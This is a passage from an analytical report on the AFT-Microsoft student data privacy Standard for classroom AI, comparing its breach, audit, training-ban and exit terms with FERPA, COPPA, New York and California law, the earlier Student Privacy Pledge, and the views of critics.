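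The district would depend heavily on Microsoft to find out which of these had happened. Access logs might show it, but Addendum B gives the Academy, not the district, the right to query them, and Microsoft must keep them for only 180 days. If the intruder first got in the previous summer, the evidence could be gone by March. A district should ask for its own access to the logs, and for Microsoft to preserve them as soon as it suspects a breach.

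### Breaches after the contract ends

Principles 9 and 10 differ on how long the duty to report breaches lasts. Under Principle 9, it continues as long as Microsoft or a subprocessor holds the district's covered data or can access it. Under Principle 10, it ends after two years or when Microsoft no longer holds any of the data, whichever comes first.

The difference matters only if Microsoft keeps data for more than two years. Suppose a district's contract ends on 30 June 2028, Microsoft keeps a few conversations for a court case, and someone steals them in 2031. Microsoft would have to report the theft under Principle 9 but not under Principle 10. The Standard's guiding principle, to protect students when in doubt, favours the longer duty. Sparks describes the responsibility as permanent, which goes further than either Principle 9 or Principle 10.

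Neither wording addresses a breach that Microsoft discovers after deleting the data. If someone stole the conversations in July 2028 and Microsoft deleted its last copies in September, it would hold no data by the time it discovered the theft in November. Read literally, both duties would have ended by then, although other laws might still require a notice. A district can close this gap by requiring Microsoft to report any breach that happened while it held the data, no matter when it discovers the breach.

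### Security tests, certificates and audits

Principle 6 sets minimum security practices, including encryption, limits on which staff can see covered data, a tested plan for responding to attacks and a way for outside researchers to report flaws. Subprocessors must meet the same standards, and Microsoft is responsible if they cause a breach. Addendum B adds details such as the encryption methods and a 24-hour deadline for removing departing employees' access.

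An independent firm must try to break into Microsoft's systems at least once a year, and the Standard states a strong preference for two tests a year for systems that serve children under 13. The Academy gets a summary within 30 days of each test and can ask for the results in confidence, but districts have no equivalent right.

Principle 5 also calls for independent certificates and reports. This was their status in the signed agreement:

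| Certificate or report | What it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether security controls worked over a period | Renewed 30 September 2025, with a bridge letter through August 2026 |
| ISO 27001 | Management of information security | Expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 27701 | Management of privacy | Expires 28 July 2027 |
| ISO 42001 | Management of AI | Not yet held, target 31 December 2027 |
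| FedRAMP Moderate | US government security authorisation | Not available for Microsoft's education products |

Microsoft's bridge letter, its assurance that nothing important had changed since its last audit, expired a week before the signing. The next yearly renewal was due around the end of September, so the expired letter doesn't mean that Microsoft's security lapsed, but a district should ask for the new report. The agreement lists the SOC 2 report and the two current ISO certificates for Microsoft 365 in general, so the district should also ask whether they cover the AI product it uses. Microsoft needs the federal authorisation only where a customer or a particular use requires it.

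ISO 42001 is the only certificate in the table specific to AI. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and monitors them. Microsoft has not completed an independent assessment for its educational AI products. If it meets its target, it will have the certificate for only about the last eight months of the Standard's two-year term.

The Standard permits this, because Principle 5 requires a provider without a certificate to be "actively pursuing" it and to name a target date. Missing the date might not be a violation if Microsoft could show it was still trying. The fact sheet summarises the rule as "Providers maintain certifications" and leaves out this allowance. The delay is awkward for an agreement about AI, but the certificate would show only that Microsoft had a sound process for managing risk, not that Study and Learn responds well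 to a pupil who mentions self-harm.

At the September briefing, Smith said it was important for the agreement to "have teeth", including provisions on audits. The audit provisions mostly give the Academy a right to documents. It can ask for current audit reports and certificates, and Microsoft's records of its use of the safety exception are also open to audit. The Standard does not clearly let the Academy or a district send its own auditors into Microsoft. Privacy experts have also raised doubts about enforcement.

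Anyone can read the trust page, where Microsoft must list its certificates, recent audit summaries and known security incidents affecting education customers. Microsoft has to update the page only once a quarter, so a parent who relied on it might learn of an incident about three months late. Microsoft must also give districts a secure way to find out what categories of covered data it processes, how long it keeps them, where it stores them, which subprocessors it uses and who has access.

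### If Microsoft leaves

Microsoft can leave the Standard before the two-year term ends in September 2028 by giving 60 days' written notice, without giving a reason. If it gave notice on 1 January 2027, it could leave by 2 March, before most schools had finished the school year.

If Microsoft left, the permanent bans on selling covered data and training on it would continue, as would the duties to delete data and report breaches. Microsoft's commitment to fund an independent study is not among the duties that expressly survive, so the study might never happen if Microsoft had not yet paid for it. New districts would have no right to the terms.

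If Microsoft stopped participating in the Standard, a district that had already adopted the terms should keep them, because they would be part of a separate contract. The Standard states this expressly for cases where the Academy or the AFT revokes Microsoft's participation, but not for cases where Microsoft leaves by choice. If the contract amendment only required Microsoft to follow "the Standard as in force", Microsoft might argue that its duties ended when it left. It would be safer to copy the protections into the contract and state that they last as long as the district's subscription, whatever happens to the Standard.

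Even then, the district would need to check its contract at renewal. The 2018 Campus and School Agreement protects customers against materially worse terms during a subscription, but lets Microsoft change the programme and require a school to sign a new agreement when it renews. If Microsoft had left the Standard by then, it could offer a contract without the protections. The permanent ban on training would still cover essays pupils had already written, but it is less clear that it would cover those written under the new contract.

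## What did Weingarten and Smith ask for in Time, and what does the law already require?

Microsoft can leave the Standard on 60 days' notice, which it could not do with a law. On 3 December 2026, the day after Microsoft published its guide, the Standard's two signatories, Weingarten and Smith (2026), jointly called for rules in Time magazine. *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too* argues that "we" can lead both in developing AI and in protecting students, but that "the window of opportunity is closing".

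That answers the familiar objection that privacy rules would hold American companies back while their competitors carried on. The Standard is some evidence for Weingarten and Smith's view, because Microsoft agreed not to train on pupils' work and went on developing AI for schools. But Microsoft had signed only three months earlier, and it has plenty of other data and customers. The same ban might be harder for a start-up that sells only to schools.

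When they announced the Standard in September, Weingarten was already making separate requests of lawmakers and companies. She told Gioino that she wanted "safeguards in law" and called the agreement "a very important first step". Sparks reported that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state legal standards. Until those existed, Weingarten wanted AI companies to take responsibility for the products they sell to schools, and she hoped the Standard would become "an industry standard". Her request to lawmakers was much more general than the 31-page text for companies to sign.

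Time is probably short. New York and Los Angeles will have to decide before the next school year whether to let pupils use AI again, and many other districts will have signed contracts and trained staff by then. States may also lose some of their freedom to act. President Trump has joined the AI industry in pushing to stop them from passing their own rules, according to the news site Common Dreams.

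### A contract until there is a law

Weingarten had been making a version of this argument for more than a year. In August 2025, a month after the AFT announced the Academy, she told a conference in Las Vegas that the union was turning to states and industry for AI regulation. The union had lost hope of broad federal rules, according to Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025).

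By the following summer, Weingarten had little faith in the states either. In *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (2026), she compared hoping for help from the Trump administration to "waiting for Godot" and complained that too many state education leaders were "keeping their heads down". The plan she presented in May included an enforceable privacy standard for AI in schools, and the Standard followed in September.

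Microsoft took up privacy law later, at least for schools. In *Building an AI-Ready America*, published in February 2026, Microsoft's senior director of education and workforce policy recommended legislation to support teachers' professional development, public-private partnerships, AI literacy, guidance on responsible use, and innovation. Guidance might well cover privacy, but it does not bind vendors. Ten months later, Microsoft's president put his name to a call for privacy rules.

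Both signatories justify the Standard by pointing to the lack of what the AFT called "meaningful" federal and state rules. National Law Review's *The Development of AI and Protecting Student Data Privacy* claims only that state and federal laws do not "directly" regulate AI products for education. Several older laws apply indirectly, because they restrict what any company may do with a pupil's data, whether or not it uses AI.

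### What FERPA lets a school share

Congress passed FERPA in 1974. It applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, and it generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from a pupil's education records. A district would struggle to use any online service if it needed consent from every family, so the rules let it treat a vendor as a "school official" under these conditions:

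- The vendor does a job for which the district would otherwise use its own employees.
- The district has a legitimate educational reason to share the records.
- The district keeps direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains them.
- The vendor uses them only for the purpose for which the district shared them, and does not pass them on without authority.

A district can meet these conditions when it licenses Study and Learn, because it has a contract with Microsoft and controls the settings. The conditions probably aren't met when a teacher opens a free account with another chatbot and pastes in thirty essays with students' names on them, because the district has no agreement with the provider and doesn't control what happens to the essays. Chalkbeat's *AI tools and student data* (2024) points out that schools are ultimately responsible for the data, and Weingarten argued there that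 teachers shouldn't have to work through the risks alone.

A promise not to train on the essays does not solve this problem. Anthropic made that promise to teachers in the summer of 2026, but Sparks reports that in August the company warned them that uploading student work might still violate FERPA unless their district gave further approval.

Weingarten says that FERPA, passed in 1974, "never envisioned the advent of AI". That is true, but the law still restricts training AI models on student records. A company that receives identifiable essays to tutor the pupils who wrote them, and then uses the essays to build a separate commercial model, has probably gone beyond the purpose for which the district shared them.

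FERPA, however, does not restrict information once a school or vendor has properly de-identified it, so a vendor may be able to strip the names from a million essays and train on the result. The Standard forbids that. It is also unclear how much of what AI products record counts as an "education record" under FERPA. *Logged In, Left Behind* (Clarke, 2026) describes fourth graders in Austin, Texas, whose learning platform logs every click, wrong answer and pause. A log of pauses that the school keeps under a pupil's name may well qualify, but Congress wrote FERPA in 1974 with paper files in mind. The Standard avoids this uncertainty by listing prompts, behavioural patterns and metadata as student data.

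The Austin pupils in Clarke's example attend Alpha School, a private school that charges up to $40,000 a year. Many private schools take no money from the Department of Education, so FERPA does not apply to them.

Enforcement is the weakest part. The department can withhold federal funds from a school, which would also hurt its pupils, or bar a vendor from a school's records for at least five years. Families can complain to the department, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* in 2002 that they cannot sue under FERPA.

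### COPPA before and after 2025

COPPA puts duties on the company instead of the school. If a company runs a commercial online service aimed at children under 13, or knows it is collecting personal information from them, it must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law. The FTC has long said in its guidance that a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

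Microsoft relies on this arrangement in the Standard's compliance checklist, where it describes itself as a "school-authorized service provider" and leaves notice and consent to the school. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement, a district that lacks the necessary consent decides which products to disable.

The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Four of them matter for classroom AI:

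- A company needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.
- A company may not keep children's data indefinitely, and must have a written retention policy.
- A company must have a written security programme for children's data.
- The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints.

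In explaining the separate-consent rule, the FTC said that disclosing a child's data to train or develop AI is not integral to a service. Gioino's observation that COPPA doesn't address how companies train models therefore fits the original law better than the current rule. But the new consent requirement covers giving data to somebody else. If a company trains its own model on data it already holds, the older limits on consent and commercial use apply instead.

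The retention rule may be more useful to schools. SchoolAI, a company that sells AI tools to schools, warns administrators that such tools can keep pupils' inputs indefinitely. When COPPA applies, it now prohibits companies from doing this with data from children under 13.

The FTC had also proposed writing the school's power to consent into the rule. It dropped this from the final version because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to FERPA, so the arrangement Microsoft relies on is still based on guidance.

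COPPA also assumes that a company collects data from a child who is using its service. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a teacher who uploads a kindergartner's photo to an AI tool to show the girl what she might look like as a doctor. The girl has never used the tool. If the teacher did this in a covered product, the Standard would protect the photo, because student data includes images of an identifiable student no matter who uploads them.

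COPPA's age cutoff is a bigger limit for Microsoft's customers. The federal law protects children online only until they turn 13, the age at which Microsoft allows pupils to start using Copilot Chat and Study and Learn. It therefore does almost nothing for the pupils who use Microsoft's main classroom chatbot. In 2025 senators reintroduced a bill, often called COPPA 2.0, that would protect everyone under 17, including most of those pupils.

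### What New York and California already forbid

New York passed Education Law 2-d in 2014 and added detailed regulations in 2020. Vendors may not sell students' identifiable data or use it for commercial or marketing purposes, which the regulations define to include using the data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". That wording would stop a vendor from training a new tutoring model on essays with New York pupils' names on them, although the state didn't write it with chatbots in mind.

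The law also applies to any outside contractor that receives student data from a school under a contract, whether or not the contractor designed its product for education. A New York pupil who switches from Study and Learn to ordinary Copilot Chat probably loses the Standard's protection but is still covered by state law.

California passed two student privacy laws in 2014. The Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bars companies from selling pupils' information, targeting advertising at them or building profiles of them except for school purposes, even if a school has signed no contract. The other law requires contracts for digital storage and educational software to keep pupils' records under the district's control and to let the vendor use them only as the contract allows.

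The first of these California laws has two relevant weaknesses. It expressly lets a company use pupils' information to develop and improve its own product, so a company could argue that it may train its tutoring model on pupils' conversations with it. It also applies only to services designed and marketed for schools and excludes general-audience products, much as the Standard later did.

Other states have student privacy laws of varying strength, and a district in a state with weak ones has more to gain from the Standard. The main differences are these:

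| | FERPA | COPPA (under 13) | New York | California | The Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Only for the purpose for which the school shared the data. De-identified data is exempt | Separate parental consent before giving data to others for training | No use of identifiable data to improve products for students | A vendor may improve its own product | No training, even on de-identified data, except for safety tools |
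| Sale and advertising | No express ban, but the purpose limit applies | Schools cannot consent to unrelated commercial uses | No sale or marketing use | No sale or targeted advertising | No sale or advertising |
| Deletion | No deadline for vendors | Once the data is no longer reasonably necessary | The contract must say what happens when it ends | At the school's request | Within 180 days, with up to 180 for backups |
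| Breach notice | None | None | To the district within 7 days, then to families within 60 | The contract must include a procedure for telling families | To the district within 72 hours |
| Who can enforce it | Department of Education | FTC and state attorneys general | State education department | Mainly the attorney general and other public lawyers | Districts that adopt it, the Academy and the AFT |

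The Standard adds little on sale and advertising for pupils in New York or California, where these practices have been illegal for years. It adds much more on training, because the laws in the table mainly protect identifiable data, while the Standard also protects the data that remains after a company removes the names. It also protects teachers. FERPA and COPPA do not cover a teacher's lesson plans, and New York's law protects teachers' data only when it comes from their performance evaluations, so a teachers' union had its own reason to want more than the law offered.

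The laws do more for families after a breach than the Standard does. If Microsoft discovered a breach on 5 March 2027, it would have to tell the district by 8 March under the Standard and by 12 March under New York law. But New York also requires the district to tell parents, and the Standard does not. A district told on 8 March would normally have to tell parents by 7 May.

None of the five gives parents a straightforward right to sue over their child's data. The Standard's main addition on enforcement is that a district can sue without first persuading a regulator to act.

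Weingarten and Smith are therefore right that the law has fallen behind on AI training, and on teenagers outside the states with stronger laws. But schools already have some rules to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Vetting Generative AI Tools for Use in School* (2024) says that older laws may already govern some high-stakes decisions. A school that lets software decide which children to assess for special education, for example, still has to follow disability law.

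### The bills so far

On 16 June 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the future of K-12 education in the age of AI. The witnesses included Erin Mote, who heads the education non-profit InnovateEDU. She also founded Project Unicorn, an initiative that represents more than 1,300 school districts (Mote, 2026).

The best-known bills deal with other problems. The Kids Online Safety Act would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors, but it would not settle what a school's vendor may do with an essay. According to Gioino, the Senate passed it in 2024, and it has stalled since its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Common Dreams mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, which has even less to do with schools, and notes that bipartisan AI bills have failed too. It also cites an NBC poll in which more than 80% of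 Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Lawmakers evidently have public support for regulation, though the poll was about AI in general.

States have moved faster on screen time than on AI privacy. In its notes on Weingarten's May plan, Tech Policy Press reports that Utah was the only state to have passed a law against screen time from kindergarten to third grade, with limited exceptions, while 12 others had proposed legislation. A law like Utah's reduces the data that young children produce but doesn't change the rules for older pupils' data.

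Governments could also act without new legislation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* argues that states and the Department of Education can use their existing purchasing and oversight powers to tackle opaque and poorly tested AI tools. A state could, for instance, refuse to put a product on its approved list unless the vendor accepted the Standard's ban on training. The ban would then apply to every company that wanted to sell through the list, including those with no interest in signing an agreement with a union.

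### How good a stopgap is a contract?

A contract has some advantages while Congress does nothing. Microsoft and the Academy could write one in months and specify details that lawmakers tend to leave vague, such as whether "training" includes benchmarking. A district that adopts the terms also gets a right to sue that FERPA does not give it.

But a contract protects pupils only if their district asks for it and the company agrees. A child's privacy depends on how alert local administrators are, and the districts with the fewest lawyers are probably the least likely to ask. Weingarten argues in her autumn essay that the federal government's role in education should be to level the playing field for low-income pupils and those with disabilities. An opt-in contract is a poor substitute for a law by that standard.

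Laws and contracts can work together. New York and California already regulate partly through contracts, by dictating terms that a district's agreement with a vendor must contain. A legislature could do the same with the Standard's ban on training and its 72-hour notice, making them compulsory for every vendor of classroom AI. The deal negotiated over months with one company would then also serve as a draft for lawmakers.

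Lawmakers would need to change parts of the Standard before making it law. If they copied its definition of a covered product, the law would not cover general-purpose chatbots, even when schools bought them for pupils. A federal law could also leave some children worse off if it replaced stricter state rules. The Standard avoids this by preserving any stronger protection a pupil has under existing law or a district's contract, and a federal law would need a similar clause.

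### Why Microsoft might want its rivals bound

Microsoft has agreed not to use pupils' conversations to improve its tutoring model, but a competitor that has signed nothing may be able to use de-identified ones in many states. A law that put the same restriction on every company would remove Microsoft's disadvantage.

The costs might even give Microsoft an advantage. Suppose the Standard's certificates, yearly penetration test and paperwork cost a company $200,000 a year. Microsoft would hardly notice, but a start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend a tenth of that revenue on compliance. Large companies can often bear the costs of regulation that keeps small ones out of the market. Microsoft would also find a single national rule easier to follow than fifty state ones, particularly if it exempted Copilot Chat and Word, as the Standard does.

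Weingarten, who has no product to protect from competition, wants a law because her union cannot negotiate with every company that sells software to schools, and because its members have to answer when parents ask where their children's data goes. In September, Michael Mulgrew described such a conversation between a parent who works two jobs and a teacher who can't give any assurance.

Smith's stated reason, according to Sparks, is that people need enforceable terms if they are to "have confidence in the technology" their children use at school. Microsoft's fact sheet likewise presents the Standard as a way of requiring AI companies in general to meet higher standards. This reason is also commercial, but parents can share it. The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles shut out careful and careless companies alike, so Microsoft suffers when a competitor mishandles pupils' data, even if Microsoft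 itself behaves well.

A law would also restrict Microsoft more than its voluntary agreement does. The company could no longer withdraw on 60 days' notice, and it would answer to regulators as well as to a union whose training academy it helps to fund. If Microsoft wanted only the appearance of regulation, it would have been better off with the voluntary agreement. Its response to an actual bill, especially one that covers Copilot Chat or lets parents sue, will show more clearly how much it is willing to give up.

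## What more did privacy and children's advocates want?

Most of the criticism dates from September and October 2026, soon after Microsoft signed the Standard. On 2 December, when the guide came out, the critics in Keierleber's EdSurge article were still discussing the Standard. Kelly Clancy, the Brooklyn parent, dismissed it as "a giant nothingburger". Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, made the narrower point that it was far from the first industry-led effort.

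Vance had wanted more than promises since at least 2025. That summer, Microsoft and other companies signed a White House pledge on AI education. Vance told Education Week (2025) that "fewer pledges and more proactive action" would be better, and that the federal government should check whether companies were making false promises about their products. She thought the companies' funding for the AFT's new Academy was more meaningful because it at least came with a dollar figure.

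The Standard does some of what Vance asked for. It commits Microsoft to specific actions, such as reporting a breach within 72 hours, but no government agency is responsible for checking that Microsoft complies. "Industry-led" is a little unfair to the AFT, which created the terms and spent months negotiating them. But Vance is right that there were precedents, and Microsoft was a founding signatory of the best-known one.

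### The Student Privacy Pledge

On 7 October 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, and a software trade association with about 800 members announced a pledge for companies that handle pupils' data. It had a dozen commitments, and Microsoft was among the first 14 companies to sign. Google and Apple were not, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* (2014), the companies promised, among other things:

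- not to sell student information;
- not to target advertising at pupils on the basis of their behaviour;
- to use data only for authorised educational purposes;
- to limit how long they kept it;
- to be open about what they collected and why.

The circumstances were much like those of 2026. Education Week (2014) reported that protests by parents and others had just brought down inBloom, a company that planned to store up to 400 pieces of information about each pupil, and that California had passed a strict privacy law the month before. In *President Obama Backs FPF-SIIA Student Privacy Pledge*, Future of Privacy Forum director Jules Polonetsky presented the Pledge as an "immediate and enforceable legal code" at a time of gridlock in Congress. Microsoft wrote in *Our pledge to safeguard student privacy* (2014) that it signed because parents and schools needed confidence in the companies they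 let into classrooms, nearly the same reason Smith gave 12 years later.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, generally liked the Pledge's commitments but not its definitions. In 2016 the EFF objected that the Pledge seemed to let companies collect a pupil's search history as long as they didn't tie it to a name, and that the Pledge covered only services "designed and marketed" for education. The EFF had complained to the FTC about Google's collection of data from pupils who used their school accounts on general-audience websites. The trade association behind the Pledge replied that this was allowed, and two years after the launch the FTC had not acted on the complaint.

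The Standard largely fixes the first problem, because it counts prompts, metadata and behavioural patterns as student data, but it repeats the second almost word for word. A pupil who opens ordinary Copilot Chat with a school account is in much the same position as one who used a school account on a general-audience Google site in 2016. FPF revised the Pledge in 2020, but Ferrari (2021), writing for the EFF, thought its loopholes still gave schools and families "false assurance".

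The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) could put a company under review or remove it from the list of signatories. It reviewed the College Board, which runs the SAT, over concerns that some of the College Board's partners were passing on data. FPF's *The College Board’s Student Privacy Pledge Status* records that the College Board changed its policies to prohibit this and regained full status.

Someone gained unauthorised access to the systems of Illuminate Education, whose software tracks attendance and grades, between 28 December 2021 and 8 January 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) asked Illuminate whether it had encrypted all its student information, and the company would not say that it had, according to FPF's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022). In August 2022, FPF removed Illuminate from the pledge and referred it to the FTC and two state attorneys general.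 FPF had never removed a company before, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022).

Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to California, Connecticut and New York. The settlement was announced on 6 November 2025, almost four years after the breach, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). The attorneys general also accused Illuminate of claiming to comply with the Pledge after FPF had dropped the company, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog. The Standard handles this better because it requires a company expelled by the Academy to announce the expulsion on its own trust page.

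The Pledge no longer existed by the time of the settlement. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had retired it on 25 April 2025, after nearly 500 companies had signed. FPF's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) explains that more than 40 states had by then passed student privacy laws, which bind companies whether or not they sign a pledge. In Mollenkamp's *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (2025), John Verdi of FPF said FPF also retired the Pledge because it was not designed for AI and starting again made more sense.

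The Pledge protected pupils even if their school had no contract with the company, but it was up to the FTC and state attorneys general to enforce it. A district can enforce the Standard itself, but only if its contract includes the terms. That is an improvement for districts with good lawyers, but the Pledge arguably offered other districts more.

The Illuminate case also suggests a way to enforce the Standard that doesn't depend on a district's contract. FPF told regulators that a company may be deceiving the public if it claims to follow a code it is breaking. A state attorney general could make the same argument if Microsoft advertised its participation in the Standard while violating it. A regulator might also take an interest in Smith's statement that every district would have the protections from 1 November.

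### What Microsoft's contracts already promised

Microsoft (2025) had already made several of the Standard's promises in its Data Protection Addendum. Under the version of 18 February 2025, customers keep ownership of their data, and Microsoft may not use it for profiling, advertising, market research aimed at new products "or any other purpose" unless the customer instructs it to. The addendum comes automatically with most Microsoft products, including Word, which the Standard does not cover.

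In an earlier FAQ for organisations that use its generative AI services, Microsoft had also promised that the foundation models behind its Copilot products would not be trained on customers' data "without your permission".

The Standard tightens this in two ways. It has no exception for permission, so an administrator cannot agree to let Microsoft train on pupils' essays. It also removes an ambiguity in the addendum, which lets Microsoft process data to "provide" a product and defines that to include improving the product's "efficacy" and "quality". Microsoft might have argued that this covered adjusting a tutoring model on pupils' conversations, but the Standard rules out that argument except for safety tools.

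The three sets of promises compare as follows:

| | Pledge, 2014 | Microsoft's terms, February 2025 | The Standard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No behavioural targeting | None without the customer's instructions | None |
| AI training | Not designed for AI | Restricted in general terms | Banned by name, except for safety tools |
| Products | Designed and marketed for education | Most Microsoft products | Generative AI designed and marketed mainly for education |
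| Who benefits | Pupils at any school that uses a signatory's service | Every customer | Districts that ask |
| Who can enforce it | FTC and state attorneys general | The customer | Districts that adopt it, the Academy and the AFT |

The addendum requires Microsoft to report a breach "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours, so the 72-hour deadline is an improvement. The Standard also adds protection for products Microsoft is still testing, because it has no general exception for previews. The addendum's main sections on personal data and security do not apply to previews, and Microsoft tells customers not to put personal data in them unless it has said otherwise. The difference could soon matter, since Microsoft plans to preview Microsoft Classroom in early 2027. A district that has adopted the Standard would have a good argument that its terms cover the platform's AI features during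 the preview.

In a few places the older terms are better for districts. Microsoft keeps most data for 90 days after a subscription ends so that the customer can retrieve it, while the Standard requires only 30. The addendum also lets a customer commission an independent audit of Microsoft if the law requires one and Microsoft's own reports don't satisfy it. Few districts would do so, because the customer has to pay for everything, including Microsoft's time. But the Standard gives districts no clear right to such an audit, so a district that rewrites its contract should make sure to keep both of these terms.

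The promises about ownership, sale, advertising and profiling were mostly old. The new parts are the wider training ban, the breach deadline, the limits on companion chatbots and on AI that acts for pupils, the independent study, and the union's power to expel Microsoft. The AFT called the agreement "first-of-its-kind", which is fair if it means the first contract between a union and an AI company. On privacy, Microsoft's own fact sheet is more accurate in describing the commitments as principles the company has "long championed".

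### Police access to pupils' data

When FPF retired the Pledge, Clarence Okoh, a senior attorney at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, was worried about police using AI to monitor and discipline students, rather than about vendors' commercial uses of data. Okoh told Mollenkamp in May 2025 that none of the recent state frameworks on AI even mentioned this police use.

The Standard, which came 16 months later, does little about this. It restricts tracking, but a district that wants tracking can approve it in writing. It also lets Microsoft share covered data to comply with the law. The older addendum is more specific, requiring Microsoft to try to send the police to the district first and, if legally compelled to hand over data, to tell the district unless the law forbids that. This protects a district from losing data without its knowledge, but it doesn't protect a pupil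 whose district is willing to cooperate.

### How ironclad are the terms?

In September, Weingarten said that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". Sparks quoted this in the 9 September Education Week article on how "ironclad" the protections were. Sparks had doubts about the data the terms leave out, based on research into how AI models can identify people from supposedly anonymous records. She did not dispute that the terms bind Microsoft.

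Sparks's point about quantity deserves more attention than it got. She wrote that pupils and teachers could upload large amounts of classwork to tools such as Copilot Notebooks over a year. The Standard limits covered products to the data they strictly need, but a tool built to work from everything a pupil has written arguably needs all of it. The rule works better against a quiz app that asks for a pupil's location than against a product designed to take in a lot of data.

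Sparks wrote that the security rules would extend to outside vendors "like Khanmigo or PowerSchool", which could mislead a district. The rules cover such a company only when Microsoft itself uses it to process covered data. If a district buys PowerSchool directly, its agreement with Microsoft does not protect the records it keeps there.

### Fairplay's case for a pause

Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, wanted schools to stop using these products for now. In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), issued on 9 September, he praised the unions for securing "important protections", particularly the limits on data collection and the bans on training and advertising. He blamed Congress and the states for leaving that work to the unions.

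But Golin thought the agreement avoided the main question: "Should student-facing AI products be used in schools at all?" He argued that there was no evidence that AI products teach children effectively, and growing evidence that they undermine learning. Fairplay wants schools to pause all generative AI products for five years, until researchers can establish whether they are safe and useful.

A privacy agreement could hardly settle that question. But the agreement includes only one of the three bans Weingarten proposed in May, the one on companion chatbots. Microsoft already blocks Copilot Chat for children under 13, so promising to keep that product out of elementary schools would have required little change.

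Golin also objected that the agreement leaves schools to "execute and enforce the contract", which he considered a job for regulators. Few districts had shown interest by December, which supports his objection. Fairplay wants industry-wide standards that attorneys general can enforce, and a right for individuals to sue.

Golin added that AI companies hope pupils who use their products in class will keep using them at night, with few protections. This objection is good where pupils switch to personal accounts, but weaker where they open Study and Learn at home with a school account, because the Standard still covers that use.

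In an Associated Press report of 15 September, published by ABC News, Golin called the safety provisions meaningful but said they would be effective only if all AI companies signed on. He also worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. The preamble of the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement makes that misunderstanding more likely by calling the Standard "a seal of excellence" for "responsible, trustworthy, and education-centered" AI. A superintendent could easily take that to mean the tutor works, though Microsoft has not had to show that any pupil learned anything from it.

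Fairplay also feared that lawmakers would decide they no longer needed to act. Weingarten and Smith both called for privacy rules in *Time* in December, so they at least did not encourage that conclusion.

### The union and its funder

The union that negotiated the Standard also runs an Academy that Microsoft helps fund. The harshest criticism of this arrangement comes from the World Socialist Web Site, the partisan news site of the International Committee of the Fourth International, a Trotskyist organisation hostile to the leaders of established unions. Renae Cassimeda argued there on 17 October, in *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), that the union was serving the company. According to Cassimeda, Microsoft is providing $12.5 million of the Academy's $23 million (more than half), OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000.

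Cassimeda also objected that no educators in the union had voted on the deal or been consulted about it, and that it excludes the general-purpose products schools use every day. She is mostly right about the exclusion, though Study and Learn, which runs inside Copilot, should be covered. She also argued that the bans on AI grading, discipline and surveillance impose nothing on Microsoft and exist to discipline teachers. She is largely right about Microsoft, but her claim about teachers goes too far, because the Standard sets no penalty for a teacher who ignores the bans.

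People with different politics had raised the conflict before the Standard existed. A blog for union members, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), counted partnerships with at least half a dozen education technology companies since 2022 and criticized the AFT for advertising free trials of the companies' software to members. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, whose criticism appears in *An Uncomfortable Union*, believe there is no ethical way to use AI, so better terms would not have satisfied them. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2025) described the exchange more neutrally, saying that the companies pay for training and get a chance to "make inroads into schools".

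Weingarten replied of the companies, "We went to them, they didn't come to us." In a July 2025 FAQ, the AFT (2025) said that it "does not endorse a specific company" and would bring its own legal, technical and policy experts to hold its partners accountable. The union's later conduct supports these claims to some extent. In May 2026, with the money already committed, Weingarten proposed both the bans on screens and AI and what Sparks called a "Big Tech tax", which a union that Microsoft had bought would be unlikely to do.

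That is a good answer to the charge that Microsoft controls the union's opinions, but it is weaker on enforcement, because the Academy would have to punish its largest funder. The companies' five-year commitment should run until about the middle of 2030, well past the end of the Standard's first term, so any decision to expel Microsoft during that term would come while it was still paying. Given this funding, Microsoft's promise to defend the AFT and the Academy, but not districts, against certain lawsuits also looks bad.

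None of this proves the money weakened the terms. Microsoft would have had reasons to keep Word out of the agreement no matter who was negotiating. The Academy could reduce the concern by publishing the complaints it receives and how it responds, or by letting an outside body judge serious violations. FPF expelled Illuminate despite having close ties to the software industry, but Illuminate was far smaller than Microsoft.

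### Who spoke in its favour

In the September reports by Education Week and the Associated Press, the only educators who praised the agreement were the two union presidents who had announced it. Mulgrew told Sparks that student privacy was "a grave concern" and that the standards were a start. Anthropic said it applauded "all efforts to drive responsible AI use in education", but it funds the Academy and was negotiating its own agreement at the time.

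District leaders have mostly responded by making inquiries to Microsoft, which are not endorsements. The most persuasive praise probably came from Golin, who had no stake in the deal and wanted the products out of schools.

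## Do the commitments answer worries about learning and well-being?

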